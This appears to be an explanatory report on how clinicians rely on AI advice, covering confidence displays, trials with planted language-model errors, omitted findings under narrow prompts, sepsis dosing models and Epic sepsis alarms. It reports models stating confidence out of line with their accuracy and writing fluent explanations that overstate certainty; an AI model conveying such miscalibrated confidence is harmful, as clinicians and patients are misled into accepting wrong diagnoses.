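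Models tend to perform worse on ambiguous images. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) grouped images by how certain the expert diagnosis was. In its comparison of radiologists with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0, which stronger models have since replaced, every score above 0.80 came from the groups with a certainty of 0.8 or 1.0, and none from the group at 0.6. Radiologists also did worse on the uncertain images, so readers may be least able to catch a model's errors on the images where it makes most of them.

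An error does harm only if someone acts on it. Suppose readers act on 80% of outputs shown at 90% confidence and 50% of those shown at 70%, whether or not the outputs are correct. If the ambiguous X-rays appear at 70%, readers act on 30 of the 60 errors. If they appear at 90%, readers act on 48, so the more confident display makes the same errors more hazardous.

Showing doubt also leads readers to set aside 42 more of the 140 correct outputs. In all, readers decide 60 cases they would otherwise have left to the model, which was right on 42 (70%) of them. Accuracy improves only if readers get more than 70% of those cases right, whether alone or with the help of a colleague or another test.

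### Stated confidence that does not match accuracy

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effect of displayed certainty by changing only the AI's stated confidence. In the first of two experiments, 126 people guessed which city a photo showed, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every condition.

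| Average confidence shown | AI advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

The AI's overconfidence raised the rate at which people followed its wrong advice from 28% to 41%, and only 26% of participants noticed it. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants about the miscalibration and gave them feedback on each task while they were getting to know the AI. About three quarters now recognized the problem and followed less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice. But they also rejected more of its correct advice, and their results were no better overall.

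More practice with feedback may work better. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence, and told them the answer each time. In the first ten trials, people accepted 62% of the wrong answers from an overconfident AI and 48% of those from an AI with standard confidence. By the last ten trials, the figures were 19% and 18%. When the researchers reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants never properly learned to use it.

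Li and Steyvers also estimated how people read a percentage before any feedback. They model the accuracy that a person expects, *v*, as a function of the confidence shown, *c*:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Someone who takes every percentage literally has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. The average starting values were *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, which means a person treats a stated 90% as about 89%, but a stated 50% as about 65% and a stated 30% as about 50%. People varied widely, but this suggests that a display of low confidence may warn operators less than its designers expect.

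The setting also made learning unusually easy, because participants had no other evidence to weigh and found out at once whether the AI had been right. Mammogram readers usually learn of a missed cancer only if the woman later develops symptoms, so a miscalibrated display could mislead them for years.

### Experiments in which showing confidence did little

Even a reasonable probability may not help the reader. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI's probabilities for a range of findings on chest X-rays and found no improvement on average. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed data from 227 radiologists in the same project and found that their accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI.

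Martin also found that, among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from the AI, perhaps because people who know when they are unsure use advice better. The difference was about half a percentage point for each standard deviation (p = 0.026). The association was weaker and not significant (p = 0.24) when Martin measured calibration within ten bands of confidence instead of from a single average.

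In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, and explaining its uncertainty did not significantly change their confidence. *Engaging with AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people shown confidence levels followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of studies in many specialties, found that displaying explanations and uncertainty had both good and bad effects.

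Some of this disagreement may come from what researchers measure. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, physicians who saw the model's uncertainty trusted its outlines on scans more (3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2) and reviewed them about seven seconds faster. These changes are improvements only if the physicians still caught the bad outlines. A safety study needs to report separately how often readers accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones.

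AI can also change a reader's confidence without changing the decision. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings after seeing the AI's output but changed their classification in only 9.7%. Their confidence usually rose, although rereading the images may have contributed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* found that readers of dental X-rays became more confident in both right and wrong answers when they used AI. Among students and general dentists, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers narrowed. If readers ask for a second opinion only when they feel unsure, extra confidence in a wrong answer can keep them from asking, even though the answer has not changed.

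### Confidence as an attribute of a hazard

An analyst who lists "the model misses a fracture" as a hazard also needs to record how certain the display makes the error look, and how often operators accept outputs that look that certain. In Rainey's study, the AI missed an abnormality on one examination with 99.3% confidence and reported one that was not there on another with 65.2% confidence. The missed abnormality is the more dangerous error because the high confidence gives the reader little reason to look again, and the miss could leave an injured patient untreated.

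Tests can also account for a model's confidence. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a 2026 test in which a confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 989 out of a possible 2,000, and the best of 16 models scored 758. A developer can use such a test to find confident errors before release, but it does not measure how many of those errors a reader would accept.

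A message that shows uncertainty is more useful if it includes a next step for the operator. In an example from *CURE-AI*, a proposed framework for clinical software, a standard system detects high blood sugar and recommends starting long-acting insulin. The alternative system reports probable high blood sugar, pauses its recommendation because 12 hours of glucose readings are missing, and prompts the clinician to sync them. The pause could itself delay treatment if the readings are unavailable and nobody makes the decision without them.

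## Physicians and diagnostic advice from language models

A physician who describes a patient to ChatGPT gets a few paragraphs of prose, usually with no percentage. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, software that learns patterns from a great deal of text and uses them to write new text. *First, do NOHARM* reports that 66% of American physicians use large language models (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025). A mammogram reader can check a mark by looking at the region it points to. Sánchez argues that checking a diagnosis is harder, because it takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently.

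### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of how wrong advice from a language model affects physicians' diagnoses. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written descriptions of patients) and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half were offered the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

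Physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), answers earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final choice and the proposed next steps. The group with unchanged advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The accuracy of participants' first-choice diagnoses was 90.5% with unchanged advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

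These averages cover all six vignettes, but the model's advice contained errors on only three. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three, the adjusted loss on the vignettes with errors was about 28 points. Consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it. Some physicians therefore never saw the errors, and the effect on those who did was probably larger.

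Sánchez points out that everyone in the trial had been trained, so we cannot tell how untrained physicians would have done. The trial therefore doesn't show that training is useless.

### Is it automation bias or just bad information?

The trial's result may reflect the ordinary effect of wrong information on reasoning rather than a bias specific to automation. A misleading letter from a colleague might have lowered the scores just as much. In the trial's registration, a larger gap between the groups counts as a sign of stronger automation bias, but either effect could produce the gap.

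The gap may also include some benefit from good advice. If physicians would have scored 80% without advice, for example, then the unchanged advice raised scores by about 5 points and the flawed set lowered them by about 7. Without a group that received no advice, we don't know how much of the gap came from each effect.

To settle the question, researchers would need another group that received the same flawed text but believed that a human colleague had written it, and a matching group for the correct text. They could then calculate:

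automation-specific effect = (loss from flawed advice labelled "AI") − (loss from the same advice labelled "human")

If the result is close to zero, the objection is right.

Before physicians had chatbots, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh et al., 2021) tested whether they respond differently to diagnostic advice labeled as coming from AI. The study gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays with written advice. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, which was wrong for two of the eight cases. The researchers told half the participants that it came from an AI system and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists and other physicians both did roughly 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the label made no significant difference. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the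 other physicians misdiagnosed both cases in which the advice was wrong.

This supports the objection, though not conclusively. The estimates are consistent with a modest effect of the label, particularly among the non-radiologists (p = 0.081). The advice was also short and fixed, whereas a language model can write at length and answer follow-up questions. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but their diagnoses were no less affected by it, so questionnaires may not measure reliance accurately.

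Whether physicians are misled by AI advice in particular or by any wrong advice makes little difference to the patient. The hazard is a physician about to act on a wrong diagnosis, and its likelihood depends on how often the advice is wrong and how often physicians accept it when it is. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. Teaching physicians about the weaknesses of AI could be enough if the problem is specific to automation, but if any wrong advice has this effect, they need an independent way to check the case. Software and colleagues also differ in how often they give advice. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians typically ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas software can offer advice on every case before they have formed a view.

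A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning. All 72 physicians again had AI training and could consult ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, which contained planted errors in three of six vignettes. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warning may work less well in practice, because other models can probably spot a planted error more easily than a mistake they would have made themselves.

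### How fluent text conveys confidence

A language model can write a confident explanation for an answer that, by its own probabilities, is little better than a guess. When it answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns each option a probability. If the user then asks for an explanation, it argues for the option it chose and leaves out the probabilities of the others. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that gives its answer a 46% chance of being correct and a reader who puts the chance at 95%.

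In a set of experiments, 301 people in the United States read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated how likely each was to be right. People tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers that came with the models' normal explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the explanation opened with wording that matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, such as a statement of uncertainty when that probability was low.

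A likely reason is that readers judge a model's text by habits that work for text from people. A human author usually needs to know a subject to write about it in precise terms, with relevant details in a sensible order. A model can write this way just as easily when its conclusion is wrong.

Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects of the questions, so physicians reading about medicine may be harder to mislead. Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether fluent language increases automation bias in clinicians. The trial by Qazi and colleagues cannot show whether it does, because both groups were offered text from the same model.

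### Three ways to explain a diagnosis

Spitzer and colleagues varied the form of the explanation. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The output was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and scans. The ranges in the table reflect whether the explanation itself was right or wrong.

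| Output | Model correct | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Correct diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list) | +2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The clearest sign of over-reliance was among the radiologists who received a list of five possible diagnoses. The researchers suggest that the list looked complete and so discouraged them from thinking of others. A list might have been expected to encourage independent thought, since doctors routinely consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early.

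They also argue that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists check the model, but the figures offer limited support for this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the diagnosis alone. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning was wrong, they followed the diagnosis 94% of the time, slightly more than when both were right. If they had checked the reasoning closely, we would expect wrong reasoning to make some of them doubt the diagnosis.

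Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better advice, since the model was right most often in that format. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy. It was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases that the model got right in all three formats or wrong in all three, but that left fewer cases in which advice could make a difference. The rates for wrong diagnoses are also uncertain, because they come from only four to seven cases per format.

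### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Citations give physicians something to check, and they usually help. Chanda, Wies and colleagues built an assistant on Llama-4 Scout that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to sources, which they tested in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). They had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing the assistant's answer and sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

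The physicians also judged whether each source supported the assistant's answer. The table shows what they did when they had disagreed with the assistant and either they or the assistant was right.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the assistant | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, assistant right: physician switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, assistant wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

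Physicians had good reason to trust an answer that a source supported. In a subset of questions rated by three physicians, the assistant was right 93% of the time when a majority thought a source supported its answer, and 66% of the time otherwise. The hazard arises when a supported answer is wrong, because checking the source then makes the physician more certain of it. However, only 48 decisions tested resistance to wrong advice, and the researchers did not assign the support at random. Some physicians may have first decided that the assistant was right and then been more willing to see support in its sources.

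### An assistant that listens to the consultation

In an ordinary consultation, the physician also has to decide what to ask. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients voiced by GPT-4o and based on 40 difficult cases. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. The physicians had no other diagnostic aids in any consultation. At the end of each consultation, they submitted up to three diagnoses.

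Physicians included the correct diagnosis in their list of possible diagnoses in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after adjustment (p = 0.01). Their first choice was correct in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.08). Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer.

The researchers also ran the assistant in the background when physicians could not see it, which gives a baseline that most studies of over-reliance lack. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it put the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for physicians who had not seen it. Many of the matching errors would therefore have happened anyway, perhaps because the same symptoms misled both physician and model. The difference between the two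 rates is consistent with over-reliance but was not significant (p = 0.09). Spitzer and colleagues counted any match with the model's diagnosis as following it, so their rates probably also include some errors physicians would have made without it.

On the easiest quarter of cases, accuracy was 7.7 points lower with the assistant, while on the hardest quarter it was 43.9 points higher. Both figures are probably exaggerated, because the researchers ranked the cases by how physicians had done without help in the same study, so some cases probably looked easy or hard by chance. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

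Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies, and they make fewer diagnostic errors. Physicians may also check the newer models' answers less, because they seldom find a mistake. Suppose, hypothetically, that wrong answers fall from 20% to 5% of all answers, while the share of wrong answers that physicians accept rises from 30% to 60%. Accepted errors would then fall by half, from 6% to 3% of all answers, while the model's errors fall by three quarters.

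### Findings that a model leaves out

A model can also mislead by leaving something out of an answer that is otherwise correct. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 short radiology scenarios. Each described a lung nodule (a small spot that may or may not be cancer) together with a dangerous finding elsewhere, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air compresses the lung and heart. Each model received the same scenario with different instructions. Shin defines the gap for a scenario as:

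gap = *R*<sub>open</sub> − *R*<sub>task</sub>

*R*<sub>open</sub> is 1 if the model reports the dangerous finding when asked for all significant findings, and *R*<sub>task</sub> is 1 if it reports the finding when asked only about the nodule. Shin counts only scenarios where *R*<sub>open</sub> is 1, so a gap cannot simply mean that the model was unable to recognize the danger.

With the open instruction, the models reported the dangerous finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the finding in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of them reported the dangerous finding. This last result is less surprising because that instruction ruled out a warning, while the request for a detailed work-up did not.

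More capable models were not always better. In a smaller set of 24 scenarios, GPT-5 never reported the dangerous finding under either narrow instruction. However, only nine scenarios had usable comparisons for the work-up request, compared with 21 for the stricter instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the finding at most 9% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported it 83% to 96% of the time. Newer models exist, and a hospital would need to test the one it uses with its own instructions.

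GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini completed the nodule work-up in about nine out of ten scenarios but left out the dangerous finding in about four out of five, so an ordinary accuracy test could miss the omission. However, the scenarios were artificial, and other language models judged the answers.

Shin tested models but not clinicians. The paper infers that clinicians may fail to notice what a model has left out, citing research on automation bias and an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which tested wrong advice rather than incomplete advice. The chance that a finding is lost is the chance that the model omits it multiplied by the chance that the physician then fails to find it some other way, and Shin measured only the first.

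The closest evidence on whether physicians are falsely reassured by what an answer leaves out comes from mammogram readers, who found fewer of the cancers that software had left unmarked. But those readers knew the software had searched the whole image. A physician who asks only about a nodule knows the question was narrow, and has less reason to be reassured when the answer mentions nothing else. The danger is probably greater when the physician does not see the question, for example if hospital software sends a fixed one about nodules at the press of a button.

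Shin also tested a remedy in which a second model checked each narrow report for important omissions. The second model recovered the dangerous finding in all 24 scenarios and raised a false alert in three of 24 scenarios that had no such finding.

Gringras (2026) found in *IatroBench* that five models left out more important information when a patient asked a question than when a physician asked about a similar case, although the two versions differed in more than who was asking. A second AI judge with a simpler procedure often missed omissions, giving a perfect completeness score to 87% of the answers that a detailed evaluation had marked down for leaving something out.

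Wu and colleagues gave 20 language models and four clinical AI tools real questions that physicians had sent to specialists, and had specialists rate the possible actions. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the system failed to recommend something the patient needed.

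In a randomized study by the same researchers, 101 US physicians wrote better management plans with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but they often left out valuable actions that the model had suggested. Such under-reliance can harm a patient as much as following bad advice. Physicians with AI help still scored lower than many of the AI systems did alone, and the researchers calculated that the physicians' plans would have scored higher than either if the neglected suggestions had been added.

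## Sepsis dosing advice and sepsis alarms

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Intensive-care doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little of either can leave organs short of blood, and too much can cause organ failure. Nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient, so a doctor who doubts a model's advice cannot look up the right dose.

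### Defining hazardous doses

The AI Clinician, a model from Imperial College London, recommends doses of both drugs for each four-hour period. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. The model used these records to estimate which doses lead to the highest total reward. It gained points if a patient survived for 90 days and lost points if the patient died.

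In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four situations in which a dose would probably be dangerous. They then counted how often clinicians in the records had chosen such a dose.

| Patient's condition | Hazardous choice | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
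| Blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Blood pressure and central venous pressure both low | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest fluid dose (over 240 ml an hour) | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

Blood pressure here is the average pressure in the arteries, in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

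Clinicians made at least one of these choices at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points (2.2%). The rows add up to slightly more than this, presumably because some decisions fit two rows. At the same points, the AI Clinician would have recommended a hazardous choice 20,079 times. The researchers then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous choice, and the count fell to 18,929, which is 12% below the clinicians' total.

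These figures compare doses clinicians gave with doses a model recommended. No patient received the model's doses. The study did not measure how many of the 18,929 hazardous recommendations doctors would have accepted. Doctors might also reject a safe recommendation and make one of the hazardous choices themselves.

The clinicians' total probably includes some reasonable decisions. Nearly three quarters of it comes from the first row, and clinicians may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Some patients were probably near the end of life, although the researchers tried to exclude them. In other cases, such as some brain haemorrhages, clinicians raise blood pressure deliberately. The model's lower count is therefore weak evidence that it is safer than clinicians.

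Reasons missing from the records also affect what the model learns. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, warns that reinforcement learning from past records assumes the records contain everything that influenced the clinicians' choices, which is rarely true. The penalty discourages only the hazards that someone has defined, and Festor and colleagues list others that a finished system should cover, such as rapid fluid infusions for patients with heart failure.

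### Doctors in a simulated intensive care unit

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested whether physicians would stop a dangerous dose in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025). They had 38 intensive-care physicians each assess six simulated patients in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. The physicians chose doses for the next hour, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their prescriptions. They also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

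The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Of the 228 trials, 152 had a safe recommendation and 76 had an unsafe one, meaning an extreme overdose or underdose of one or both drugs. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones.

The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. This assumes that the colleague would have stopped the dose, which is likely with doses this extreme but was not tested. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion far more often than senior ones (70% compared with 28%), so a hospital that relies on this barrier needs someone available to ask. Colleagues can also weaken the barrier. In one unsafe trial per physician, the nurse, following a script, tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior,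 agreed to let an unsafe dose through.

The stopping rate may understate how much the advice influenced physicians. After an unsafe recommendation, they changed their own vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after a safe one. A physician could therefore refuse the machine's dose and still move their own dose closer to it. In at least one scenario, the change came mainly from physicians who also asked for senior help, so a colleague might have corrected the dose.

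### What the physicians looked at

The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all the difference came from fixations on the recommendation itself. The screen also showed four explanations, including the patient data that mattered most to the recommendation and the predicted effect on the patient's risk of death. Physicians did not look at these significantly more when the advice was unsafe. Nor did they return to the chart, monitor or mannequin more often, although we might expect them to if they were trying to work out what was wrong.

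Physicians seem to have rejected the unsafe doses mainly because the doses looked wrong. But the experiment provides little evidence on whether better explanations would help. Each patient's explanations were the same whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe, so they did little to help physicians tell the two apart. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest difference in how long physicians looked at the explanations in the two cases. Physicians' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how much they had looked at it, so developers cannot rely on favourable ratings as evidence that explanations work as a safety check.

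### The cost of rejecting safe advice

Half of the barrier's performance is how often it lets safe advice through. A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe, but a usable system would make far fewer dangerous errors. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recommendations are unsafe and that physicians stop the same proportions as in the simulation:

| Recommendations | Stopped | Not stopped |
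|---|---|---|
| 20 unsafe | 17 | 3 |
| 980 safe | 284 | 696 |

About 94% of the rejected recommendations would be safe. Real physicians might reject fewer as they came to trust the system, but they might then also stop fewer unsafe ones.

Nagendran and colleagues argue that under-reliance, in which a doctor rejects a safe dose, is the less dangerous error because the patient still receives the usual care. The rejection does little harm if the doctor's own choice is just as good, but a system can improve on usual care only by sometimes recommending doses that doctors would not have chosen. Festor and colleagues point out that doctors must then distinguish unusual doses that are better from those that are harmful. If they judge mainly by how unusual a dose looks, they will reject some of the system's most valuable advice along with its worst errors.

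### Extreme errors and plausible ones

Festor and colleagues conclude that bedside clinicians appropriately reject the vast majority of unsafe recommendations. Their results support this for extreme doses under favourable conditions. The physicians had no time pressure and no other patients to look after. The researchers had told them that the AI had done well on past records but had not been tested prospectively, which may have made them more careful. The researchers also asked them directly whether they would stop each dose, which a busy doctor might never consider. The researchers warn that such extreme doses could exaggerate the stopping rate.

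*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors saw patient records on a computer, some with the AI Clinician's actual recommendations. For the same patients, doctors who saw the recommendation and doctors who saw no advice prescribed fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 ml an hour. Adding an explanation made no clear difference. The researchers could not tell whether the advice had improved the prescriptions, because there were no agreed correct doses.

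*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 228 US critical-care physicians. It used a different model, which had appeared to outperform clinicians overall on past records but did worse in complex cases. Five sepsis experts rated every available treatment for six complex cases without seeing the model's output. A physician's choice counted as optimal if it had the highest expert rating for that case. Each physician saw one of three forms of advice, and also made one decision without any.

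| Advice | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendations alone. They also did better than physicians without advice, though not significantly (p = 0.077). But they were not good at telling which recommendations to adopt. Seeing a treatment recommended raised the share of physicians who chose it from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. In the simulation, by contrast, physicians stopped unsafe doses almost three times as often as safe ones.

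Physicians often adjusted poor advice, which seems to have protected them. The researchers arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluid choices along one side and vasopressor choices along the other. When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose a treatment one step away from it 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% without advice (p = 0.09). These neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be optimal than treatments further away. Some physicians said that an unexpected recommendation had made them think harder about the patient.

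This kind of adjustment works only if a better treatment is close to the poor recommendation. With only six cases, it may have been partly luck that one was. A physician who moves one step towards a recommendation that is wrong in every respect will end up with a worse plan. Partial adjustment also did not protect the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, who usually gave a wrong grade when the suggested grade was wrong.

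Physicians who saw several options adopted them more often, whether the options were good or poor, and some found the conflicting suggestions frustrating. Sivaraman and colleagues had expected this less prescriptive form of advice to protect physicians' independent judgment, as the pilots' diversion experiment also suggested it might. When the model wrongly listed good treatments as ones to avoid, the share of physicians choosing them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

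Moderately wrong doses are also dangerous because they can accumulate. In the eye-tracking study, physicians' first fluid doses differed from the group mean by an average of 217 ml an hour, so an excess of 100 ml an hour would hardly stand out. Over four days, that excess would add 9.6 litres, before allowing for what the patient loses, which is nearly the 10 litres in the fourth hazardous scenario. The simulation included only one decision per patient, so it could not detect this kind of error. A hazard analysis should therefore check the running total as well as each dose.

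A pilot of the AI Clinician at two London hospitals, listed on MedPath, could test some of these points at the bedside. It was designed to ask doctors whether they would change their prescription and whether they would intervene if the machine gave its dose automatically. The registry entry reproduced in AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* lists the study's status as unknown and was last updated in February 2023.

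### Epic's sepsis alarms

Far more hospitals use software to detect sepsis than to choose doses. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018 that gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes and can trigger an alert when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported results for 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the probability that the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model in that study caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In 1,000 stays, that means about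 23 true alarms, 170 false alarms and 47 sepsis cases with no alarm.

Epic disputed the findings, saying that a higher threshold would be appropriate for physicians and nurses because it would reduce false positives, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would also miss more cases. The two sides also disagreed about when sepsis begins. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers objects that the billing codes Epic had relied on are too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Later studies found that the model's performance varied widely by hospital, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

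These results are for the first version. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on data from their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at every site. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organizations were still using the first.

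Even the better model produces mostly false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The reason is that sepsis is uncommon, as the formula for the share of alarms that are true shows:

share true = (*s* × *p*) / (*s* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*))

Here *s* is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, *c* is the share of patients without sepsis that it does not flag, and *p* is the share of all patients who have sepsis. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the AUC was highest, these values were 0.60, 0.96 and 0.018. For every 10,000 patients there, the model would flag about 108 with sepsis and 393 without it.

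Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found similar results when they ran the new version silently at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. At a threshold that detected 82% of sepsis cases, 11% of flagged patients had sepsis. Neither study measured how clinicians respond to true and false alarms, so neither shows how many detected cases lead to earlier treatment.

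### How false alarms make true ones easier to ignore

If seven out of eight alarms are false, a nurse or doctor who dismisses one is usually right. Because no harm follows, the next dismissal takes less thought. A true alarm looks the same on the screen as a false one, so the clinician may dismiss it just as quickly. This effect is called alarm fatigue, and it leads to under-reliance on the outputs that matter most.

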